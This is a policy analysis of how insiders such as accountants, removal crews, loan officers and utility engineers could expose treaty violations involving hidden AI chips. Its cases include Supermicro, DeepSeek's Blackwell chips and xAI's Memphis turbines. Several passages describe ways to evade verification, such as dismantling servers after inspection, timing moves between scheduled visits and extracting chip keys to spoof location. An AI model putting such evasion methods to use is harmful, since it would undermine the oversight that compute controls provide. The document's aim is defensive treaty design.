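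| Insurance schedule | A risk manager, against the value of equipment at each site | A site with much more equipment than the party declared |
| Lease | A property manager, against rent payments | A missing building, or space that doesn't exist |
| Electricity bill | A site's energy manager, against the meter and the forecast | A hall declared as empty or switched off |
| Customs papers | A trade-compliance officer, against the invoice and packing list | Missing imports, or a false destination or end user |

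Most of these staff would see only part of the evidence. An accounts-payable clerk who approves a payment for 5,000 chips doesn't know whether the treaty body knows about them, and a large company may spread its orders over dozens of clerks. The fixed-asset accountant sees more, because the fixed-asset register combines all the purchases and usually shows where each machine is. If a party declares 20,000 chips and the register lists 25,000, this accountant could recognize the breach from the declared total alone. The evidence is also precise, since the register and the supplier's delivery notes should show the same serial numbers.

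The draft treaty requires companies to update the chip register every 90 days. Companies already close their books every quarter, so the same accountants would probably prepare these updates. A company that wanted to falsify them would have to involve the accountants or give the job to someone who doesn't normally do it, which the accountants would notice.

Sales staff hold the other half of the evidence, because they know how many chips their company sold to each customer and the buyer doesn't control their records. They can also notice suspicious timing. In early 2025, as new export restrictions due on 13 May approached, Liaw allegedly texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May. A treaty with a starting date would give cheats the same reason to hurry, and a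 salesperson would notice a customer that wanted a year's supply in a month.

### A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents

A company hiding 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to conceal both the purchase and the power bill. A cluster of this size draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). If it ran all year, it would use about 87.6 gigawatt-hours.

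Sixteen H100-equivalents, the draft treaty's threshold, cost about $500,000 in 2025, which gives a rough price of $31,000 each. The example assumes electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly what a large industrial customer pays in the United States.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chips | 10,000 × $31,000 | $310 million, once |
| Depreciation over five years | $310 million ÷ 5 | $62 million a year |
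| Electricity | 87.6 million kWh × $0.08 | $7 million a year |

The purchase costs the same as 44 years of electricity. Yearly depreciation is about nine times the power bill, and electricity would have to cost 71 cents a kilowatt-hour for the two to be equal. These prices could be well off without changing the result. If newer chips provide the same computing for half the money, depreciation is still more than four times the power bill. The table leaves out the building, cooling and network, which would add to the capital spending.

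So capital spending is the stronger sign for someone in finance, and not only because the sum is large. A $310 million order needs approval from senior managers, a contract, several payments and probably some financing. The invoice also names the product, while an electricity bill gives one number for everything on the meter. The hidden cluster would raise that number by 10% at a site that already uses 100 megawatts, and an energy manager would want to know why. At a site that uses a gigawatt, the increase would be 1%, which a warm summer could explain.

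Power bills can reveal chips that a shell company bought and installed in the party's own data center, because the site's electricity use goes up even though the purchase never appears in the party's books. The bills also keep arriving for as long as the cluster runs, while most purchase paperwork ends within a few months. A new energy manager might therefore notice something that the whole procurement team had agreed to ignore two years earlier.

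Neither sign helps much at the smallest scale the draft treaty covers. Sixteen chips would use about $11,000 worth of electricity a year. Buying them for $500,000 would stand out at a small firm but look routine at a university or a bank.

### What an ordinary audit would miss

Outside auditors already check listed companies' accounts, but they could miss a hidden cluster because they work on investors' behalf and look for errors big enough to change an investor's decision. A common rule of thumb sets that threshold at around 5% of profit before tax. For a company with $50 billion in annual pre-tax profit, that is about $2.5 billion, eight times the price of the hidden cluster. The company could record all 10,000 chips as ordinary office computers, and the auditors could still properly approve the accounts. Auditors also sometimes miss errors much larger than the cluster's price. Arthur Andersen,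 WorldCom's outside auditor, approved the company's 2001 accounts, which contained $3 billion of false assets.

A treaty audit would have to count chips, with no dollar minimum, including those that a party rents or a subsidiary owns. The auditors would also need to visit in person. Even a careful count can go wrong, as the 2,107 units in Company-1's warehouses suggest.

An auditor can also resign, which can warn a verifier without revealing any confidential figures. The accounting firm EY resigned in the middle of its audit of Supermicro in October 2024, and its departure was public and damaging. Such a warning is vague, though, and the reports about Supermicro do not link EY's resignation to the alleged smuggling.

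### Chips with no known owner

A verifier could also start from the chip makers' total output and subtract what parties have declared. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, has tried something like this from the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

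Most of those 4.5 million chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that have simply never published how many they bought. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of them, leaving about a million, which they take as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very generous, because all the remaining chips would have to belong to one owner and sit in one place.

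But the 15.7 million chips with known owners may not all be accounted for either. Epoch has matched only about 3 million chips, 15% of the world total, to specific facilities. For most of the others, outsiders may know who owns a chip but not which building it is in, and an owner could leave some of them off a declaration. Any tally based on sales would presumably have counted servers that were already in China as Company-1's. The totals are also too coarse to reveal a single site, because rounding to the nearest 100,000 chips could hide as many as five clusters of 10,000.

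Epoch had no access to company books. If sales staff at the chip and server makers gave a verifier their customer lists, and the customers' accountants confirmed what had arrived, the unexplained remainder should become much smaller. Cleaning up the records of chips bought second-hand or through brokers before the treaty would still take years.

### Forged books and other people's names

A party willing to lie to a treaty body could also lie in its accounts, and WorldCom suggests that false entries don't take many people. Five members of its finance department, from chief financial officer Scott Sullivan down to two accounting managers, later pleaded guilty. The fraud was vulnerable because they never forged the supporting documents, which would have had to come from suppliers. A party that hides chips has a similar problem, since the seller keeps its own copy of every invoice. Hiding them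 also raises the party's tax bill. A company that leaves $310 million of chips out of its accounts can't deduct them from its taxable profit, which would cost it about $65 million at the American rate of 21%.

A party could avoid forging anything by having someone else buy the chips. In a Florida case that Gerut describes, prosecutors say two men set up a fake real estate company in Tampa and shipped 400 Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The buyer's accountants see nothing of such a scheme, so the seller's staff become the main witnesses. Sellers do sometimes stop these purchases. One company's compliance controls blocked the $170 million order for 750 servers, even though the group had allegedly faked the papers naming buyers in Thailand. But like cloud providers, sellers can struggle to find out who really owns a customer, and salespeople who earn commission have little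 reason to look hard.

Spending from a state budget is a more serious problem. A defense ministry has no shareholders, pays no tax on its equipment and can classify its purchases. Its finance officers usually hold security clearances and may face prison for talking. If the country also makes its own chips, the seller's staff are under the same government. Financial records would then be of little use to a foreign verifier, except where the chip factories buy materials and machines from abroad. This approach works much better for companies like Meta or Alibaba, which publish accounts and buy from suppliers in several countries, than for a military program.

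Baker and colleagues argue that forgery becomes harder when staff may talk, because the false records must match what many people remember and might say in interviews. The two cases support this only in part. At WorldCom, the accountants who made the false entries kept quiet for more than a year. Vinson and another manager had considered resigning in 2000 over an earlier set of false entries, but stayed. Yet Vinson and Myers both admitted the truth on the day the auditors showed them the entries. In the Supermicro case, a Company-1 executive allegedly sent Liaw an article about chip smugglers with the message "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly tried to reassure the executive and then kept asking about orders.

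People who falsify records may well not come forward, but they may find it hard to defend a particular entry to someone who has found it. A verifier could choose payments at random, ask the accountant who booked them to open the accounting system, and trace each payment to a machine on the declared list. An accountant involved in the falsification would have to invent an explanation on the spot, while one who wasn't could answer easily.

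Written messages can also become evidence. In the case of the 750 servers, prosecutors have put in the court record a message in which one of the accused allegedly reassured a partner, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence against us."

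## Chips moved after inspection: what logistics and installation workers see

An accountant who traces a payment to a machine learns where it is that day, but the owner could ship it elsewhere the next week. Journalists have reported that smugglers did this with thousands of Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek then used them to develop a model. American rules have always required a license to ship Blackwells to China.

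Export controls are national laws, so this was not a treaty breach. But the smugglers allegedly waited until an inspector had left, and that method would work equally well against a treaty's register of chips.

### What people have said about DeepSeek's chips

In December 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips, citing six people with knowledge of the matter. They said smugglers had sent servers to data centers in countries that were allowed to buy them, then dismantled the servers and imported the parts into China. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) notes that the countries were unspecified and that the smugglers waited to dismantle the servers until the installations had passed inspection by server equipment companies.

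Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* describes more of the alleged steps. Shell companies bought enough servers to fill a data center in Southeast Asia and installed them properly. Server makers sent contractors to confirm that the installation worked and complied with export rules. Smugglers then emptied the site rack by rack and took the servers across the border in suitcases. They reportedly preferred eight-chip servers to Nvidia's rack-sized systems. An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so the suitcases presumably held boards removed from the servers.

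Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it pursued every tip. Alleyne (2025), in *Nvidia Denies 'Far-Fetched' Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China's DeepSeek*, also treated the report as unverified, but pointed out that American prosecutors had just exposed a scheme involving more than $160 million in older Nvidia chips. Large-scale smuggling was therefore not far-fetched, even if this route was unproven.

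In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, and that the chips were probably in its data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't respond. The official's statement supports the claim that DeepSeek had the chips, but provides no evidence about the dismantled data centers.

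### What the published models revealed

Better evidence about the chips came in November 2026 from DeepSeek's own models. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Faint traces of these numbers survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a search through about six trillion combinations of settings for the ones that reproduce those traces.

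DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in April 2026, matched the B200 or B300, Blackwell chips that usually come in eight-chip servers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released the same month, matched the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia mostly sells in racks of 72. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the matches were far too strong to be chance. The method shows which type of chip produced a model's starting numbers, and the same type very likely did the training.

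Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Flash took 1,000 to 1,500 chips and V4-Pro 2,000 to 2,500, which is consistent with "several thousand". But the fingerprint can't show where the chips were. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) raises the possibility that Chinese developers used data centers overseas, where renting chips was mostly legal until November.

The suitcase story also fits poorly with V4-Pro, whose training would have taken 28 to 35 full racks weighing more than 40 tonnes in total. Smugglers could have taken the racks apart or changed which systems they bought, or DeepSeek could have rented this capacity abroad. There is now strong evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells, but the story of how the chips reached China still depends on what the six people said.

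### Who handled the servers

No worker on this route has publicly described it under their own name. The table therefore uses the reported steps and ordinary shipping practice to estimate what each worker would have seen and could have shown a verifier.

| Worker | What was in view | What might have looked wrong | What they could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor's sales staff | An order for hundreds of servers | A new company with no obvious customers | The order, the buyer's written assurances, the serial numbers shipped |
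| Installer | Real servers going into a real hall | An internet connection too small for a cloud business | An installation report listing each server's position |
| Manufacturer's inspector | A working data center that matched the order | Very little | A dated report, photographs, a list of serial numbers |
| Removal crew | Nearly new servers leaving a finished hall | The timing, or an order to remove labels | The work order, photographs of the serial numbers |
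| Freight forwarder | Boxes, weights and addresses | Heavy "spare parts" leaving a site that had only just opened | The booking and packing list |
| Customs broker | Documents, and usually not the goods | A description or value that doesn't suit the weight | The customs declaration and the recipient's name |
| Technicians at the destination | American servers arriving in pieces | Missing labels and no manufacturer's support | Serial numbers read from the running chips |

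The removal crew was probably best placed to notice something odd. The 3,000 Blackwells cost about $210 million at the price Unemployment Labs uses, about $70,000 a chip, and few businesses install that much equipment and remove it soon afterwards. There are innocent explanations, such as a bankruptcy or a sale to another data center, so the crew would need to know where the servers were going to recognize a breach. Even without knowing that, they could give a verifier the date they emptied the hall, which would be very useful to someone who also had the inspector's report.

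If smugglers really used suitcases, they would have needed couriers but perhaps no freight forwarder or customs broker, who would normally keep the most paperwork. Even at eight chips a trip, a high estimate given the weight, 3,000 chips would take 375 trips. A courier knows that the trip is secret and perhaps who is paying, but has no documents and has personally broken the law.

The technicians at the destination could prove the most, since they could read the chips' serial numbers by running a command. But they had little reason to think anything was wrong, so a technician in Inner Mongolia might have known exactly which chips were in the racks without thinking of them as evidence. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), based on reporting trips around Asia, describes independent Chinese repair shops where salvaging parts from banned Nvidia boards is ordinary work. GamersNexus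 writes that in China "it's just a market", although the American government calls the trade a black market.

### The inspector saw real servers

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that inspectors were shown replicas. In the DeepSeek story, inspectors allegedly saw real servers, correctly installed, in the country where the buyer said they would be. If so, their reports were true when they wrote them, and more training wouldn't have helped them much. The reports would even have protected the smugglers, because a manufacturer with doubts about the buyer could check the file and see that the site had passed.

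Suppose the first inspector had recorded the serial numbers of 400 servers. If smugglers had then emptied the hall, a second visit would have revealed it at once. If they had taken only 10% of the servers and left the rest running, an inspector who asked to see 30 of the recorded servers, chosen at random, would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9^30). The inspector would need to read the serial numbers from the running machines rather than from their labels, because smugglers can move a label to another box.

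Unemployment Labs assumes that the largest of these training runs lasted two to three months. If treaty inspectors came every 90 days on a known schedule, a party that could move chips quickly might fit most of a run between two visits and put the chips back before the second. Unannounced visits would make that much riskier.

Nvidia knew about this weakness before the DeepSeek story appeared. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) repeats a December 2024 report that the company had asked Supermicro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they bought. It is unclear how many sites they checked, or whether any belonged to the network in the DeepSeek story.

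Return visits can also produce ambiguous findings. American workers found Nvidia products ordered by Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, still in boxes at a technology park, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. A buyer might leave servers in boxes because the building isn't ready, or because it plans to ship them elsewhere. An inspector would have to return with the same list of serial numbers to find out which. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026 over the risk that its chips would reach unauthorized users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it cooperated with American inspections. It has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

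### A serial number in a loan filing

In late November 2026, a serial number exposed a server in a way that the six people's accounts had not. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from a local bank and offered computer hardware as security. The filings gave a serial number, which Bloomberg's reporters identified as belonging to a GB300 rack with 72 Blackwell chips, apparently installed in a Shanghai data center. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once claimed these systems were too big to smuggle. A rack is two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. (Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, formerly controlled Megaspeed.)

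Reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had assembled the rack. Bloomberg published the story on a Friday. By Sunday evening, Gigabyte had matched the number to a sample unit that it had shipped with an export license to a customer in Malaysia at the end of 2025, almost a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese article *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清* (黃, 2026).

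Gigabyte required customers to promise in writing not to divert servers and told them they couldn't rent the computing power to Chinese-backed companies, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). It believed it had since sent the same customer a few more shipments. A written promise gives the seller grounds to sue, but Gigabyte would not have learned from it that the rack had moved.

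A loan officer in Shanghai was best placed to notice. The officer presumably wanted the serial number because a lender must be able to identify its collateral. The officer had the one fact that a manufacturer or an American investigator needed, but had no reason to think it was important.

Gigabyte says it can't yet confirm that the rack is in Shanghai. It is comparing its own records with customs documents and has asked the customer for proof of where the equipment went. The caution is reasonable, because the filing proves only that somebody wrote down the serial number. A dishonest borrower could copy the number from a rack in Malaysia to get a bigger loan. An inspector with access to the rack could settle this in a few minutes.

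### Checking a chip's location without a visit

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep track of chips once a verifier has counted them. Inspectors could install security cameras that show whether any declared chips leave the building, which needs no new technology but requires access to the site. Or servers in known places could send messages to the chips and use the replies to verify their approximate location.

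The second method relies on the speed of light. A signal in a glass fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, and Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, is about 4,300 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur. A chip in Hohhot would therefore need at least 43 milliseconds to reply to a test server in Kuala Lumpur, whatever software it ran, while a chip in a data center near the server could reply in one or two.

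A cheater could try to have another computer answer for the chip. Each chip signs its replies with a secret number, its private key. Scher and Thiergart see protecting that key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could have an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur reply on the chip's behalf. A smuggler may not be able to extract the key, but a government laboratory might.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, to help combat smuggling (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Such software can monitor only connected servers, so smugglers would probably unplug them before moving them. If several hundred servers stopped reporting in the same week, that would be a good reason to send an inspector, and the staff on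 site could tell the inspector what had happened.

### Six people and one official

The Information's account is hard to assess because its six sources are anonymous. "People with knowledge" could include someone who packed the servers, someone at DeepSeek who used them, and someone at a rival company who heard the story secondhand. Six sources are much better than one if they learned of the scheme separately, but not if they all heard it from the same person, and readers can't tell which happened. Nvidia could not investigate without a company name or an address.

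The American official was also anonymous and had political reasons for speaking, since Washington was then arguing over whether to let Chinese companies buy the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip. But the official added a location, which suggests that the government had its own information and wasn't just repeating the news. That information might have come from an informant, an intercepted message or a supplier's records. The official's refusal to say which protects the source, but it also prevents anyone else from judging how good the information is.

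Governments would face the same choice under a treaty. A state that learned of a breach from one technician could accuse its rival without showing its evidence, or show it and perhaps expose the technician. The challenge inspection in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers a way around this. The accusing state names a building, and inspectors go there and read the chips' serial numbers, so the accusation no longer depends on the technician. A statement like the one in February, which named a company and a region, might be almost enough for such a request, but nobody had the right to inspect a data center in Inner Mongolia.

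Nvidia said it had received no tips. If that is right, six people talked to reporters but none told the company that could have traced the chips. That isn't very surprising, because a reporter promises to protect a source's identity, whereas a chip maker might share the name with a customer, the police or a court. A treaty body would have to offer at least as much protection as a newspaper does. It should also ask each person for a chip's serial number, because one serial number would probably have tested the DeepSeek story better than six more anonymous sources.

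### When customs officers work for the violator

When chips are smuggled, local law often supports workers along the route who report it. *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Malaysian customs took 30 servers from a network suspected of using the country as a transit hub. *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a Chinese national has faced charges over 917 smuggled servers. A freight forwarder in Kuala Lumpur who is suspicious of a packing list can call the authorities, who have reason to act.

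At the destination, by contrast, people had little reason to hide the chips from others in China, so records of them exist. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that banned B300 chips turned up in the state-owned carrier's network. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) presents evidence from procurement records. Another borrower at the Shanghai data center had described a Blackwell server to a finance company owned by a local government agency.

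If China had signed a treaty and then broken it, the state itself would want to keep the same chips secret. It could classify the procurement records and tell banks to leave serial numbers out of their filings. A customs broker who reported a strange shipment would be reporting it to the violator. Workers in the United States would face the same problem if their government broke the treaty, although a free press and independent courts would make it harder to silence them.

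A state could also avoid the border by moving chips from a declared site to a secret one in its own territory. It would need no distributor, forwarder or customs broker, and the removal crew and drivers could be soldiers. A few dozen people might then handle several thousand chips, and all of them would risk prison by talking.

However, a treaty would give the verifier powers that neither Nvidia nor the American government had in the DeepSeek case. Inspectors could return without warning, keep cameras at the doors and compare every serial number with the register. They might then catch the removal of declared chips without help from insiders. A state that expected this would try to keep the chips off the register from the start. That is easiest with chips from its own factories, where only the workers who made and packed them know how many there were.

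## An undeclared site or extra capacity: what builders and utility workers see

A party could break a treaty by building a site that it never declares, or by fitting more capacity into a declared site than it reports. Either way, the unregistered chips need a building, electricity and cooling. The people who supply these know how much power and cooling a site has, which limits how many chips it can run. A dispute over gas turbines at an AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how unreported capacity can come to light, although the rules there concerned air pollution.

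### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

In June 2024, after months of private negotiations with local officials, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in Memphis to train its chatbot, Grok. It soon began installing gas turbines on the site to generate electricity, and nearby residents were the first outsiders to notice them. The fullest timeline is *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group that has since represented opponents of the project in court. On 1 August 2024, the group asked the county health department for the site's permits, and the department found none.

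In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines. On 9 April, the law center obtained aerial photographs showing 35. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* reported that the company had permission for 15, but it had only applied by then. Within days, the Memphis mayor, Paul Young, whom the law center describes as speaking for xAI, said that just 15 of the 35 were running. Running turbines are hot, so the law center had the site photographed again with a thermal camera, and the images of 24 April showed more than 30 in operation.

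Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that county officials maintained the turbines didn't need a permit, despite a longstanding federal policy that they do. The law center says xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the NAACP, a civil rights organization, threatened in June to sue. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports that thermal images from 1 July still showed 24 on the site. The county approved 15 the next day and decided that "temporary" turbines needed no permit. The law center appealed, but the local air pollution board dismissed the case as moot in December. In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that even temporary turbines need permits.

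By then, xAI was doing much the same thing across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center. The public found out in November 2025, when neighbors complained about the noise. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP together with the law center, counted 27 turbines without a permit (*NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*) and reports that xAI then added six more (*NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*). Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines in March 2026, but the NAACP sued in April and asked the court in May to order a shutdown.

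### Who knew before the photographs

None of these accounts names the turbine supplier or the gas utility, or describes what their staff knew. But the supplier's dispatcher sent each turbine to an address in Memphis and could have given an exact count on the day of delivery. The gas company's engineers have to size the connection, so they would have known roughly how much gas the site would use, though not necessarily the number of turbines. To produce 10 megawatts, a turbine that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about as much gas as 15,000 American homes use.

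Outside consultants also knew about xAI's plans. Trinity Consultants, which worked for the company, described the second Memphis data center and its scale in a technical document for the EPA before most residents had heard of the project. The law center obtained the document through a freedom of information request. E&E News calculated in *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis* that supplying the planned power would take 40 to 90 turbines of the type xAI meant to use.

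These workers had no obvious reason to report anything. The county said the turbines were legal, and a pipefitter was unlikely to know what was in the permit application. The law center had the application, which listed 15 turbines, so it only needed a count of those on site. It also had no job or contract with xAI to lose.

A camera could record the turbines because they stood outdoors. Extra racks of chips inside a hall wouldn't show up in a photograph, although their power and cooling equipment might. The photographs also came more than eight months after residents had reported the turbines, long enough for Meta to have done Llama 3's planned training three times. A dispatcher who had seen the declared figure could have reported the extra turbines before anyone switched them on.

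### What each trade can work out

A party might declare 10,000 H100-equivalents at a site but build it to hold 30,000. Tradespeople could estimate the real number in several ways, most of which start from power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150 megawatts when they include the network switches and other equipment around the chips. At the higher figure, the declared capacity would need 15 megawatts and the actual capacity 45.

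The electrical engineer who designs the substation, which lowers the voltage of the incoming power, knows the maximum power the site could draw from the grid. A 45-megawatt substation doesn't prove a breach, because designers often install spare transformers and an operator can say that it plans to expand. The utility's metering staff have better evidence, because the meter shows how much power the site uses. In Memphis, however, some of the power came from on-site turbines, whose output a grid meter wouldn't record.

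**Cooling.** Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling contractor can estimate the site's power use without seeing the substation. Contractors measure cooling in tons of refrigeration, each about 3.5 kilowatts. The declared site needs about 4,300 tons and the real one about 12,800.

Outsiders can estimate cooling from satellite images of rooftop fans, as Epoch AI does. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that real capacity can be twice or half its estimate, depending on the fan speed. Epoch's method might therefore put the 15-megawatt site as high as 30 megawatts and the 45-megawatt site as low as 22.5, so it couldn't always distinguish the honest site from the dishonest one, though the technician who sets the fan speed could.

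**Fiber.** Cabling crews can closely estimate the number of chips. In a large cluster, each server connects to a "leaf" switch, and the leaf switches connect to each other through "spine" switches. Teague and colleagues cite a standard design for 8,192 chips that uses 256 leaf switches, or one for every 32 chips. At that ratio, the declared site would need about 310 leaf switches and the real one about 940. Crews who lay fiber between buildings can also tell whether two separately declared halls work as one cluster.

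**Floor.** A rack of 72 Blackwell chips loads the floor with more than two tonnes per square meter, while designers usually allow about 250 kilograms per square meter for offices. A structural engineer would realize that an "office building" designed to hold such racks wasn't for offices. The engineer might learn nothing from the ground floor of a warehouse, which has to carry heavy loads anyway.

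Power and cooling staff would struggle to tell an AI cluster from a cryptocurrency mine, which also uses a large, steady amount of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. The cabling crew would find it easier, because mining machines don't need a fast network between them.

Builders would also know about rooms that an inspector never sees. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that data centers have no hidden rooms for undeclared clusters, and a site foreman could say whether the drawings shown to an inspector match what the crew built. They also suggest using the records of companies that supply specialized data center parts other than chips. A verifier could search a chiller manufacturer's deliveries for large orders to addresses with no declared data center, even if the manufacturer's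 staff suspected nothing.

### Code names and confidentiality agreements

Companies commonly plan ordinary data centers under code names, buy the land through shell companies and ask utilities and local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. They do this for commercial reasons, such as keeping land prices down and competitors uninformed. In Ohio, residents were fighting a secretive 600-acre project publicly represented by a company registered in Delaware. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* reported that the developer appeared to be Meta.

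Since legitimate projects do all this too, a utility engineer can't treat secrecy as a sign of a breach. The engineer may know a customer's load to the nearest megawatt without knowing who the customer is. That matters less if the treaty's register lists sites by address, because an engineer who knows that a 45-megawatt connection runs to a particular field needs only to check whether that field is listed and with what capacity. Utility staff would need access to the register, which a state might refuse on security grounds.

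Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cancel confidentiality agreements for protected reports, but an electrician who signed one years ago is unlikely to know that. Parties could require contractors to print the exception in their agreements.

### How small a site satellites can find

If a site isn't on the register, there is no declared figure to contradict, and a verifier first has to find the place. Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) divide enforcement into stopping misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips under control, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute cap falls and the sites get smaller, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. If the verifier tracks every new chip, it needs to do this search only once, when the treaty starts.

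The table combines their findings with the time each site would take to reach the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP cap, at the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Buildings with similar equipment | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large ones | 3 days |
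| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings | 9½ months |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling equipment usually found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of this size are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container.

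Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. A utility analyst looking for a steady 10-megawatt load has a manageable list to check, since by one estimate there are 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide. But millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much electricity as the container. Smaller sites also employ fewer people, so there are fewer insiders to report what satellites miss.

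The 10-megawatt figure comes from one small study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it can't show where in that range the program starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge relying on a single analysis. They think it proves that data centers can be detected at 10 megawatts, but that smaller ones might be detectable too, especially by intelligence agencies with better tools.

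These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They describe this range as very uncertain.

Epoch's survey suggests that searching is harder in practice. Epoch finds candidate sites through news reports, permits and company documents, then confirms the details with satellite images. According to 404 Media, it admits that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and that it could be missing many centers below 100 megawatts, ten times Clymer's figure. Recognizing a data center in an image is easier than knowing where to look, and a single builder could solve that problem by providing an address.

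The higher the cap on training compute, the more builders it would take to make a hidden site that could break it. The container is enough to break the 10^24 cap, but Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals that would ban training runs above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. At Llama 3's rate, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. A state in a hurry would want 100,000 chips, which would take about nine and a half months but need well over 100 megawatts.

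### The covert program in Plan A

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who disclosed the Bing test. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and move their AI chips into data centers that both can audit.

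The Plan A scenario assumes that China cheats. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains that the two countries trace 98.5% of existing chips, while China hides the other 1.5% and trains a military AI on them. The group behind the scenario calculates that this AI would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of AI computing is in large sites that countries could declare. Kokotajlo argued that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the legal projects.

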